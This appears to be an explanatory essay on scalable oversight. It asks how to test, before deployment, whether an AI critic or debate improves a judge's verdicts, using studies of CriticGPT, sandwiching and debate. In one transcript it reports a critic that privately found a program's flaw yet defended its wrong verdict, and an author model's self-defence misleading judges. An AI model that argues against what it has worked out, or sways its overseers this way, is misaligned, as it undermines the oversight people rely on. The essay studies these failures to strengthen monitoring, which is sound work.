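# Checking before deployment whether an oversight assistant improves a judge's verdicts

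## Judges, assistants and the question to settle before deployment

Much of the oversight of AI systems consists of verdicts, in which a person or another model reads a piece of AI output, such as a program or an answer to a medical question, and decides whether to accept it. The verdict may determine whether the output reaches a user. It may also serve as a training signal that shapes what the model produces later. As models take on harder work, reviewers find it harder to tell good output from bad, and one response is to give the reviewer an AI assistant. Researchers study such arrangements as a form of *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that let a weaker reviewer, human or machine, supervise a more capable system.

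Assistants of this kind are already in routine use. OpenAI runs an automated reviewer on every code change proposed inside the company, and by October 2025 the same system handled more than 100,000 outside changes a day (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Sometimes a model gives the verdict itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that approves or denies a coding agent's riskier actions in the user's place.

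An oversight assistant may improve a judge's verdicts, add cost without changing them, or make them worse while the judge grows more confident in them. Finding out which requires a check on a small set of cases with known answers before anyone relies on the assistant for a new kind of work.

### A team with a critic

Suppose a software company lets a coding model write changes to its product, and an engineer accepts or rejects each one. (The problem would be much the same if a smaller model did the engineer's job.) Some months ago the team added a critic, a model that reads each change and lists suspected bugs for the engineer. At the time, the coding model was writing short, self-contained Python functions. The team checked the results and found that with the critic's notes, the engineer caught more of the bad functions and rejected hardly any more of the good ones.

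The coding model has now started writing database migrations, which are scripts that restructure stored customer data. These can involve several files, and a faulty migration can permanently destroy records. The team would like to use the critic on migrations too.

The *judge* is whoever gives the final verdict, here the engineer. The *assistant* is the AI model that gives the judge a critique, evidence, an argument or a recommended verdict, and the *author model* is the one whose output the judge assesses. Assistant and author can be the same underlying model with different instructions, as they are in OpenAI's code review. An *unaided judge* sees only the task and the output, while an *assisted judge* is the same judge who also sees the assistant's contribution. The team wants to know the *lift*, which is the assisted judge's score minus the unaided judge's score on the same cases.

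To measure lift, the team needs *ground truth*, meaning whether each output is actually good, or the closest available approximation. For a short function, a thorough set of tests comes close. For a migration, it might take a database specialist an afternoon with a copy of the live data. Because labeling can take this long, the team will have trusted labels for only a small set of cases, the *audit sample*. It will have to use that sample to estimate lift on the *target distribution*, the mix of cases that the assisted procedure will handle once it is live.

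Each verdict then falls into one of four boxes.

| | The change is sound | The change is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Judge rejects** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A false rejection means some rework for the team, while a false acceptance can mean losing the data. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that when verdicts feed back into training, accepting a wrong answer also teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. So an assistant could leave the total number of errors unchanged and still be well worth having, or disastrous, depending on which kind of error becomes more common.

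### What an assistant can supply

The team's critic offers *critique*, which means it reads the task and the output and describes any apparent faults. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find faults in model-written code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working answers and record them, so that there was a known answer to check against. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. It also reported far more trivial or non-existent bugs than the humans did. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, and made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT.

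Spurious claims have a price, because somebody has to check them. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of showing an engineer one more finding as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where the first term is the chance that the finding is right times the cost it would save, and the others are the cost of checking it and the expected damage if it is wrong. On this reckoning a critic that finds more real bugs can be worth less than a quieter one. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer flags) to keep the false alarms down.

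In *consultancy*, a model argues for an answer with no critic, and the judge may question the model. Experimenters often assign the side, so that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it would choose itself, which is closer to everyday use. For example, a coding model that explains why its own migration is safe is an open consultant.

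*Debate* adds an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, assuming that when two equally able models argue opposite sides, the truth is easier to defend. In the looser version that Elasky and colleagues use, one model proposes an answer and the other is free to agree with it, which makes this version quite similar to critique.

With *evidence retrieval*, the assistant supplies material and leaves the conclusion to the judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and rates a sentence as accurate or not. They showed different groups of people different parts of its output. On 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence, its ratings were right about 60% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone. People who saw its search results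 and quotations reached 73.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and ratings, the gain over working alone was no longer significant.

An assistant can be a worse judge than the judge it assists and still help, if it contributes something other than its opinion. For example, a critic that could not tell a good database migration from a bad one might still improve the judge's verdicts if it reliably pointed to the line that deletes a column.

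### Why an assistant may not help

An engineer working with a critic may do worse than the better of the two would alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), pooled 106 experiments on combinations of humans and AI. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. This is a strict standard, because a team can improve on its human member and still fail it, and the overall effect disappeared among experiments from 2022 and 2023. The breakdown by relative skill is probably more useful than the average. The combination tended to beat both when the humans were better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

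The migration team's critic may be no better informed about migrations than the engineer, in which case its notes mostly add reading time. Or the critic may be good, but the engineer skims its notes after a run of false alarms. The engineer may also copy the critic's view and treat a clean report as proof that the change is safe. Trębacz and colleagues call such over-reliance a serious risk in their own deployment. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues, with models as judges, suggest that the critic's skill and the judge's attention both matter. Debate helped in three of five model pairings, the ones in which the critic classified answers better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims.

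The team's own good result on Python functions is some evidence about migrations, but it is hard to know in advance how much. McAleese and colleagues report an encouraging example in which CriticGPT, a critic trained mostly on code, found real faults in other kinds of work. They ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When second annotators re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favour, since the 24% comes from answers it had already flagged and the 6% from "flawless" answers in general.

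Other results point the opposite way. The code in the CriticGPT experiments was short, with no multi-file changes, and Trębacz and colleagues describe that critic as unsuitable for practical deployment. When they cut the thinking budget of its much stronger successor, its ability to find known bugs declined faster on model-written code than on human-written code. So a critic's performance can depend on whether a model or a person wrote the code, as well as on the kind of code.

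A check that favours an assistant can become out of date even when the task and the pool of people stay the same. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By the last round, the search results and quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and the fullest display, which included the assistant's ratings and confidence, lowered raters' accuracy on the low-confidence cases below their unaided score.

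### The experiments of 2022 and 2024

Early experiments needed a way to test help with tasks that the judge cannot do reliably. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used *sandwiching*, an idea from the year before. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people act as the judges and work with the model, without help from the experts. The experts only mark the results at the end, so the experimenter can check the judges' verdicts against correct answers that the judges did not have.

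The experiment used existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants chatted with a language model about either specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a reading test. The stories had a five-minute limit, which made it impossible to read them in full.

| Accuracy in Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
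| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Pooled vote of people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

The improvement is large on both tasks, but the study was small. Each participant answered 100 questions per condition, and the results rest on four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each group for doing so well unaided that the model could add little. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which no deployed judge would see. The pooled vote was overconfident on MMLU, where it was right 81% of the time on questions that reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

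Recchia and colleagues later reanalyzed these data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were *less* likely to answer correctly. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. A person who does this can score higher than both the model alone and their own unaided score without being able to catch the model's mistakes, but the advantage shrinks as models come to know what the person knows. Participants may also have had longer conversations about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't establish that they used this strategy. In two new studies, with tasks chosen to make participants' prior knowledge matter less, Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple forms of help they tested.

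The debate experiments of 2024 had mixed results for a different reason. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also used QuALITY, but hid the story from the judge. The debaters could read it, and a tool verified the passages they quoted. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

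These are big gains, but Khan and colleagues note that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information. A debater who quotes the decisive passage shows the judge something the judge could not otherwise see. The engineer with a migration on the screen can already see all of it but needs help understanding it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations across nine tasks, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side. For the team's decision, the relevant comparison is with a judge who answers the question without an assistant, and that result depended on the task. When only the debaters had the source article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article helped more. On text questions in mathematics,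 logic and general knowledge, where everyone had the same information, one judge model did better with debate and another showed no significant difference. The weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy. Judges mostly agreed with the consultant, so they scored well when it had chosen the right answer and badly when it had chosen the wrong one. This should worry anyone who relies on a coding model to assess its own work.

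These models are several generations old, and none of the percentages is a sensible estimate of a current critic's effect on a current judge. Later work has narrowed the question from whether debate or critique helps in general to when a particular assistant helps a particular judge. Elasky and colleagues propose checking before deployment whether those conditions hold.

The migration team could run a full sandwiching experiment, with hundreds of migrations, specialists to label them and several engineers working with and without the critic. That could take months, and the coding model might well have changed by the end. The team could also switch the critic on tomorrow, based on the results for Python functions. Between these options, the practical problem is to find the least evidence that would justify extending the assisted procedure to migrations.

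## Evidence that assistance helps when the critic classifies better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose a fairly small check that compares how accurately the critic and the judge, each working alone, say whether outputs are right on a few labelled cases of the new kind of work. If the critic does better, the next step is to read some assisted verdicts to see whether the judge tests what the critic says. They propose leaving the critic out if it doesn't do better or if the judge doesn't test its claims. The migration team would need verdicts on the same migrations from the critic and from the engineer working alone, and would then need to look at how the engineer handles the critic's notes.

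The *assistant–judge gap* is the assistant's score as a classifier minus the unaided judge's score. In the experiments behind the proposal, this gap distinguished the pairs of models that gained from a critic from those that didn't.

### The experiment

In each trial, an author model wrote a solution to a problem, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Hidden tests or an exact answer key determined the correct verdict. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution, as the engineer does with a migration.

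The same judge model worked in four formats.

| Format | What the judge sees besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Opening-only consultancy | The solution |
| Consultancy | The solution and the author model's speeches defending it |
| Opening-only debate | The solution and the critic's first assessment |
| Debate | The solution, the critic's first assessment, and two rounds of speeches from both sides |

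Despite their names, opening-only consultancy is the judge evaluating a solution unaided, and opening-only debate adds one critique of that solution. The critic was another copy of the author model, free to agree or disagree with the solution. Within a pairing, Elasky and colleagues generally kept the solutions the same across formats, so that a change in the verdicts would reflect what each format added.

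The code problems were 976 programming-contest tasks from the CodeContests+ dataset. The logic problems were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Five pairings each matched a stronger author model with a weaker judge. Three were tested on code, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The other two, one from Google's Gemini family and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus, were tested on logic. In every pairing the author model solved more problems than the judge, by a modest margin for gpt-oss (68% against 59%) and a very large one for Gemini (63% against 13%).

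### The gap and the lift

The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. Differences below are in points, where one point is 0.01. The gaps follow from the critics' published error rates.

| Critic and judge | Task | Assistant–judge gap | Lift from one critique | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +19.5 | +18.5 | +14.0 |
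| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +17.9 | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +12.0 | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.7 | +2.3 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | −5.8 | −1.6 | +1.4 |

Three pairings gained a lot and the other two showed no detectable gain, though an effect smaller than about three to five points could have gone undetected. Elasky and colleagues use the last column as their main result. The gains in that column split the pairings into the same two groups as the gaps do, but within the groups they don't follow the order of the gaps. The Opus pairing, for example, has the smallest gap of the three successes and the largest gain. When gains are measured against the unaided judge, their order matches that of the gaps exactly and their sizes nearly match.

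In the three successful pairings, the weaker judge, when assisted by a critic, scored within about three points of the critic itself, so how much the judge gained depended on how far behind the critic it had started.

Elasky and colleagues stress that the critic helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points of all cases in the three successful pairings, while false rejections barely changed. This is partly because the critics' own mistakes were mostly missed faults. Objections to correct solutions made up under 2% of the critics' verdicts on logic, but 3% to almost 11% on code.

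The results are more mixed when compared with the unaided judge. One critique reduced the larger Qwen judge's false acceptances from 17.0% of cases to 7.9%. The unaided Opus judge had a different weakness, which was rejecting many correct grids. The critic cut its false rejections from 21.0% to 0.8% but raised its false acceptances from 16.0% to 19.2%, or about four more puzzles. Although this is a lift of 14 points, a team that fears losing customer data should probably not want it, because false acceptances rose.

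### Why being good at checking was not enough

In all five pairings, checking a solution was easier than finding one. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems classified 76–91% of the solutions correctly. This gap is a common argument for AI critics, because a model that can't reliably write a correct migration might still spot a faulty one. In two of the pairings, though, the critic didn't help despite the gap.

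The larger gpt-oss model solved 68% of the problems and, as critic, was right about 80% of the time. The smaller model solved only 59% but, judging alone, was right about 83% of the time. Checking was easier than solving for both models, and the critic had little to offer the judge. Comparing the critic's checking with its own solving would not have revealed this, nor would comparing how many problems each model solved, because neither comparison measures how well the judge checks alone.

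The migration team could easily make the same mistake if they were reassured by evidence that the critic finds faults in migrations that the coding model failed to avoid. That evidence wouldn't show that the critic finds faults the engineer misses.

### Whether the judge checks the critic

For the other half of the proposed rule, Elasky and colleagues argue that a judge benefits only if it tests the critic's claims rather than merely summarising them as testimony. To measure how often judges did this, they had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written verdicts and answer a questionnaire about each. A verdict counted as verified if the judge had done some work of its own, such as tracing the code by hand or constructing a counterexample. The rates below cover only correct verdicts.

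| Critic and judge | Unaided | Consultancy | One critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |

In the two pairings that showed no improvement, the judges checked much less when a critic was present, and with a single critique the gpt-oss judge nearly stopped checking. The code figures rest on a few dozen verdicts each, and no human had checked the reviewing model's labels. Small differences in the table mean little, but a fall from 67% to 16% is too big to be sampling noise.

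Elasky and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with summaries of individual cases and print three of the transcripts in full. These transcripts don't fit their account of the behaviour very well.

In the successful code example, the program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the author model's program reported that no tree existed only when *s* was below *n*. The unaided judge re-ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the program would output a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

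In the full transcript, the critic's official verdict is that the program is *correct*, and the judge marks both the program and the critic wrong. According to the summary, the critic had argued from the correct lower bound. The critic worked out that bound in private reasoning that leaked into its speech, but then decided to defend its original verdict anyway. The author model's next speech discusses the same boundary case, so it had probably seen that reasoning, and the judge may have seen it too. If so, the judge found something useful in the critic's text while rejecting its verdict.

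The successful logic case is similar. The critic noted that the author model's answer repeated the input grid in a second corner, but then dismissed its own objection and endorsed the answer. The judge rechecked the repetition, found that the input appeared only once in each worked example, and rejected the answer.

The failure comes from the gpt-oss pairing. The task was to find how many grid points one must block to seal off a disc of radius *n*. The program rounded *n* up to a power of two and multiplied by four, so it printed 64 for every radius from 9 to 16, although a larger disc needs more blocked points. The critic correctly called the program wrong, but its argument was about a different program, one that multiplies *n* itself by four. It also objected that the program would print 0 for a radius of zero. The judge read the submitted code, saw that it handled zero separately, dismissed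 the critic and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The judge checked the critic's claims, which were false, but did not check the program's formula. The judge's "expected" answer for a radius of 10 was just the number that the formula gives. The published summary wrongly describes the judge as inventing a special case for zero and ignoring a sound objection.

None of this affects the main scores, which come from automated tests, but it makes the verification rates harder to rely on, because the case summaries draw on the same model-written reviews. The disc example also shows a limit of the gap as a measure, because the critic gets full marks for a correct verdict even though nothing it said would have helped a careful judge find the fault.

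### Other explanations for the gain

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate outperforms consultancy only because it uses more computation and gives the judge a second set of arguments. On code, they gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. With the larger Qwen models, the judge scored 0.695 with one consultant, 0.717 with two, and 0.833 with debate. The difference between one and two consultants could easily be due to chance. With the smaller Qwen models, the judge did significantly worse with two consultants than with one. They did not run this comparison on the logic puzzles.

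In a more informative experiment, Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen pairing's solutions and critiques and changed only the judge, replacing the 35B model with the 122B one. They also tried both judges with a simpler prompt, which dropped the original instructions to distrust the author model's defence of its work, trace an example by hand, reject a program only on a concrete failing input, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt.

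| Judge and prompt | Unaided | With one critique | Lift | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | +10.1 | +7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 | +4.6 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | +5.7 | +1.9 |

With a critique, the judge's score stays close to 0.846 across judges and prompts, near the critic's own score of about 0.856. The unaided scores vary, and the critique adds less when the judge does better alone. With the stronger judge, the gain of debate over consultancy falls from 0.140 to 0.033. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain is no longer statistically significant.

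This is the paper's best evidence that the gap matters, because Elasky and colleagues changed the gap deliberately and the lift changed with it. The result also weakens the case for using a critic. A better judge with no critic achieved about three quarters of the critic's improvement, and deleting a few paragraphs of sceptical instructions achieved almost half. Those instructions had apparently led the smaller judge to invent faults in correct programs. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7.3 points, the figure with the simpler prompt, as the more reliable estimate of what debate adds to consultancy for this pairing.

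The gpt-oss judge scored lower in every format with the simpler prompt, partly because it began returning verdicts that the software could not read. The critic did not detectably help that judge under either prompt.

The final comparison left out the rebuttals. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first assessment gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable. So almost all of the benefit came from one critique rather than from the debate that followed. This suits the migration team, whose critic writes its notes once, without debating.

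### The results of February and June

A few months earlier, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. They used smaller models, with GPT-5-mini arguing to a GPT-5-nano judge and Qwen3-8B to a Qwen3-4B judge, on everyday Python tasks and an older set of ARC puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge the proposed answers without any arguments did as well or better in nearly every condition.

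The worst results came when two models each proposed a solution to a Python task and then debated. Judges accepted wrong solutions 90% of the time after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no arguments. When both solutions were wrong, judges seemed to conclude from the confident exchange that one of the debaters must be right. At the time, Elasky and Nakasako attributed the results to judges being too credulous.

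The May paper gives a different explanation, attributing the many false acceptances to faulty tests and ambiguous specifications in the Python benchmark. That may well be true of the Python tasks, but it can't be the full explanation, because debate also tended to do worse than consultancy on the ARC puzzles, where an answer either matches the grid or doesn't. With one proposed solution and the GPT-5 models, for example, judges were right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Debate did better there only when the debaters picked the best of four drafts for each speech. The paper doesn't examine whether the assistant–judge gap predicts which of the February conditions failed, though that would have been a natural question.

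The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that accompanied the paper, explained why they had left out mathematics. Models kept reaching correct final answers through nonsensical steps, so a critic could find a real flaw in the reasoning and still be wrong about the answer. The June rewrite of the post (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on olympiad problems with final answers, and counted debate as helpful in five of eight pairings overall.

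That count uses consultancy as the comparison. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, which looks like a success, but it scored 0.750 with no help. The debate had only undone the harm that the consultant did. For the larger Qwen models one critique did raise the unaided score, from 0.641 to 0.709, and for the smaller ones it made no difference. Measured against the unaided judge, then, the critic clearly helped in four pairings out of eight. (In the comments on the post there is also a dispute about whether macro-F1 flatters debate. In plain accuracy, the larger Qwen pairing's 14.0 points on code become 7.6.)

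In the June rewrite, Elasky and colleagues also added an analysis of how judges use the critic. They split the cases by whether the critic was right and compared the judge's recall, a measure of how often it reached the correct verdict, between the two groups.

| Critic and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
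| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Some of the drop is expected because the cases that fool the critic are probably harder for everyone. Elasky and colleagues advise against comparing the rows for the same reason. They still conclude that much of debate's benefit likely comes from the critic's better classification, and that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping". This seems to conflict with the May account, in which the larger Qwen judge supposedly verified its correct verdicts 97–98% of the time when a critic was present. By this measure, the same judge was still wrong on more than half of the cases the critic got wrong. Perhaps it did a lot of visible checking that seldom led it to overrule the critic. If so, a transcript full of worked examples is weak evidence that a judge would catch a critic's mistake.

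### How far to trust the rule

Elasky and colleagues found the gap between critic and judge using the same five pairings that it is meant to explain. They also looked at the judges' raw ability and at the difference between checking and solving, but neither separated the successes from the failures. With three successes and two failures, an irrelevant measure would rank every success above every failure one time in ten, and trying several measures makes such a chance match more likely. The researchers acknowledge this and call the rule a well-supported hypothesis within their own experiments.

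The close match between gap and lift is also less impressive than it looks, because both are differences from the unaided judge's score, so a judge that does badly alone raises both. If the judge copies the critic, the two are equal by definition. The experiments do show that these judges, given a strong critic, ended up close to the critic's level, but we don't know whether other judges would. For example, an engineer who has learned to ignore the critic after a run of false alarms could have a large gap and no lift.

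The case for the checking condition is weaker. In the two failed pairings, the judge checked less and the critic also had no real advantage, which would explain the result on its own. Elasky and colleagues seem inconsistent here, since they write both that these judges had "no better signal to import" and that the judges failed to use the signal. Separating the two conditions would require a strong critic paired with a judge that doesn't check, or a judge that checks carefully paired with a critic no better than itself. The replacement of the Qwen judge comes closest to the second case, but Elasky and colleagues don't give verification rates for the new judge.

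My guess would be that checking matters for a different reason from the one they give.

A judge that copies a better critic becomes more accurate on average without checking anything, but it also repeats all of the critic's mistakes. For the migration team, the serious error is a fault that the critic misses and the engineer would have caught alone, and the average score can improve even when this happens.

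In every pairing, the critic and the judge came from the same model family. Related models may well miss the same faults, so the rule may not hold for a critic and a judge that miss different ones. Suppose that the engineer and the critic each catch 70% of faulty migrations, so that the gap is zero. The critic adds nothing if both miss the same ones, but if their misses are independent and the engineer recognises a real fault once the critic has pointed to it, together they would catch 91%. Under the rule, the team would drop this very useful critic. A commenter on the post asked about mixed families, and the authors promised to run the experiment, but neither the May paper nor the June rewrite includes results from it.

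All the judges were models, too. The contrast in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) is a good reason for caution about applying a rule derived from model judges to an engineer. That study is not a replication, though, because it assigns its debaters the positions they must defend.

There also seems to be no published case of anyone using the rule as intended, by measuring the gap on a small sample, predicting the lift and then checking the prediction on new cases. Elasky and colleagues calculated gap and lift from the same problems, using up to 976 per pairing. A team with forty labelled migrations would estimate both much less precisely.

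The gap is still worth calculating because it needs only the critic's verdicts and the unaided judge's. A large negative gap should make a team doubt that the critic's recommended verdicts will help, while a large positive one makes a fuller trial look worthwhile. But most of the work in either measurement is labeling, which takes a specialist an afternoon per migration. Once the team has the labels, it can also have engineers judge the same migrations with the critic's notes and measure the lift directly.

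## Choosing the baseline and the score

Suppose the migration team has its labels, and its engineers have judged the same migrations with and without the critic's notes. The team still has to choose a baseline for the assisted verdicts and a way to score them, and either choice can change the conclusion.

| Baseline | What the team learns if the assisted judge beats it |
|---|---|
| The unaided judge | The assistant improves this judge's verdicts |
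| The judge after consultancy | An independent critic does more for the judge than the author model's defence of its own work |
| The assistant's verdict alone | The judge adds something to the assistant |
| Accepting everything | Reviewing the work is better than trusting the author model |

Elasky and colleagues published the error rates needed for all four comparisons on their code and logic problems. The figures below are percentages of correct verdicts.

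| Critic and judge | Accept everything | Judge alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge with one critique | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 80.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
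| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 79.8 |

Every assisted judge easily beats a baseline of accepting everything, even the gpt-oss judge, which gained nothing from the critic. But no assisted judge beats the critic's own verdict by more than about two points, so on accuracy alone a team could have used the critic's verdicts and dropped the judge.

The team may still have good reasons to keep the judge. An engineer can be accountable for a migration in a way that a critic can't, and might catch a rare disaster that hardly affects the average. But the team should then keep the engineer for those reasons, not because the assisted score is high.

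### Consultancy as a baseline

Debate experiments often use consultancy as the baseline, but it can be misleadingly easy to beat. In the mathematics results that Elasky and colleagues added in June 2026, every judge had a lower macro-F1 score after hearing the author model defend its answer than after seeing the answer alone.

| Critic and judge | Judge alone | After consultancy | After debate | Debate minus consultancy | Debate minus judge alone |
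|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +3.4 | −5.0 |

In the gpt-oss pairing, debate only made up for the harm the consultant did. About two thirds of the apparent gain in the larger Qwen pairing was the same kind of recovery, and the smaller Qwen judge would have done better with no speeches.

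Consultancy is a sensible baseline if it matches current practice. If the engineers already read the coding model's explanation of why each migration is safe, the team will want to know whether the critic improves on that. The team should also test hiding the explanation, which takes no extra work. Hiding it would have gained between 7 and 11 points on these mathematics problems.

The baseline is even weaker when the experimenter assigns the consultant's side. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that beating this baseline only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side, which is the wrong one half the time.

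### Beating simple deference

Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight procedure should also beat a judge who simply believes the model. Both of their experiments show how a procedure can improve a judge's verdicts by a respectable amount and still fail that test.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem, and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three right. Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

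Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have done significantly better by copying the model's direct answers, which were right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both sides had no significant effect on overall accuracy. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, although that comparison was exploratory.

The second experiment gave people a better chance. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions, with about twenty minutes of online research on each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". As before, 75% of these answers were right. One group also received a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up when checking its answer. That group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which was not a significant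 difference. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested lines of research likely to be productive, so the experiment tested fairly poor assistance.

A separate group of ten people, not randomly assigned, worked with a search engine and no AI. They averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. So a person alone, the model alone and the two together scored roughly the same, even though adding a person to the model required twenty minutes of paid work.

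The research did make participants more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. That is plausible, but a question that misleads GPT-4 may also have misleading sources online, so careful research could also raise confidence in a wrong answer. Either way, a judge's growing confidence is poor evidence that the assistance is working.

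In the version published in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple procedures they tested. The models also date from 2023. But the argument about deference doesn't depend on the models, and it matters more as they improve, because copying a better model is harder to beat.

In these experiments, people consulted the same model whose answers they were judging, so trusting the assistant was the same as accepting every answer. The migration team has a separate critic, so it needs both comparisons.

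A procedure can score well through deference alone, without any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine one called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With a mostly truthful model and a weak judge, OpenTrust would score better than most real procedures.

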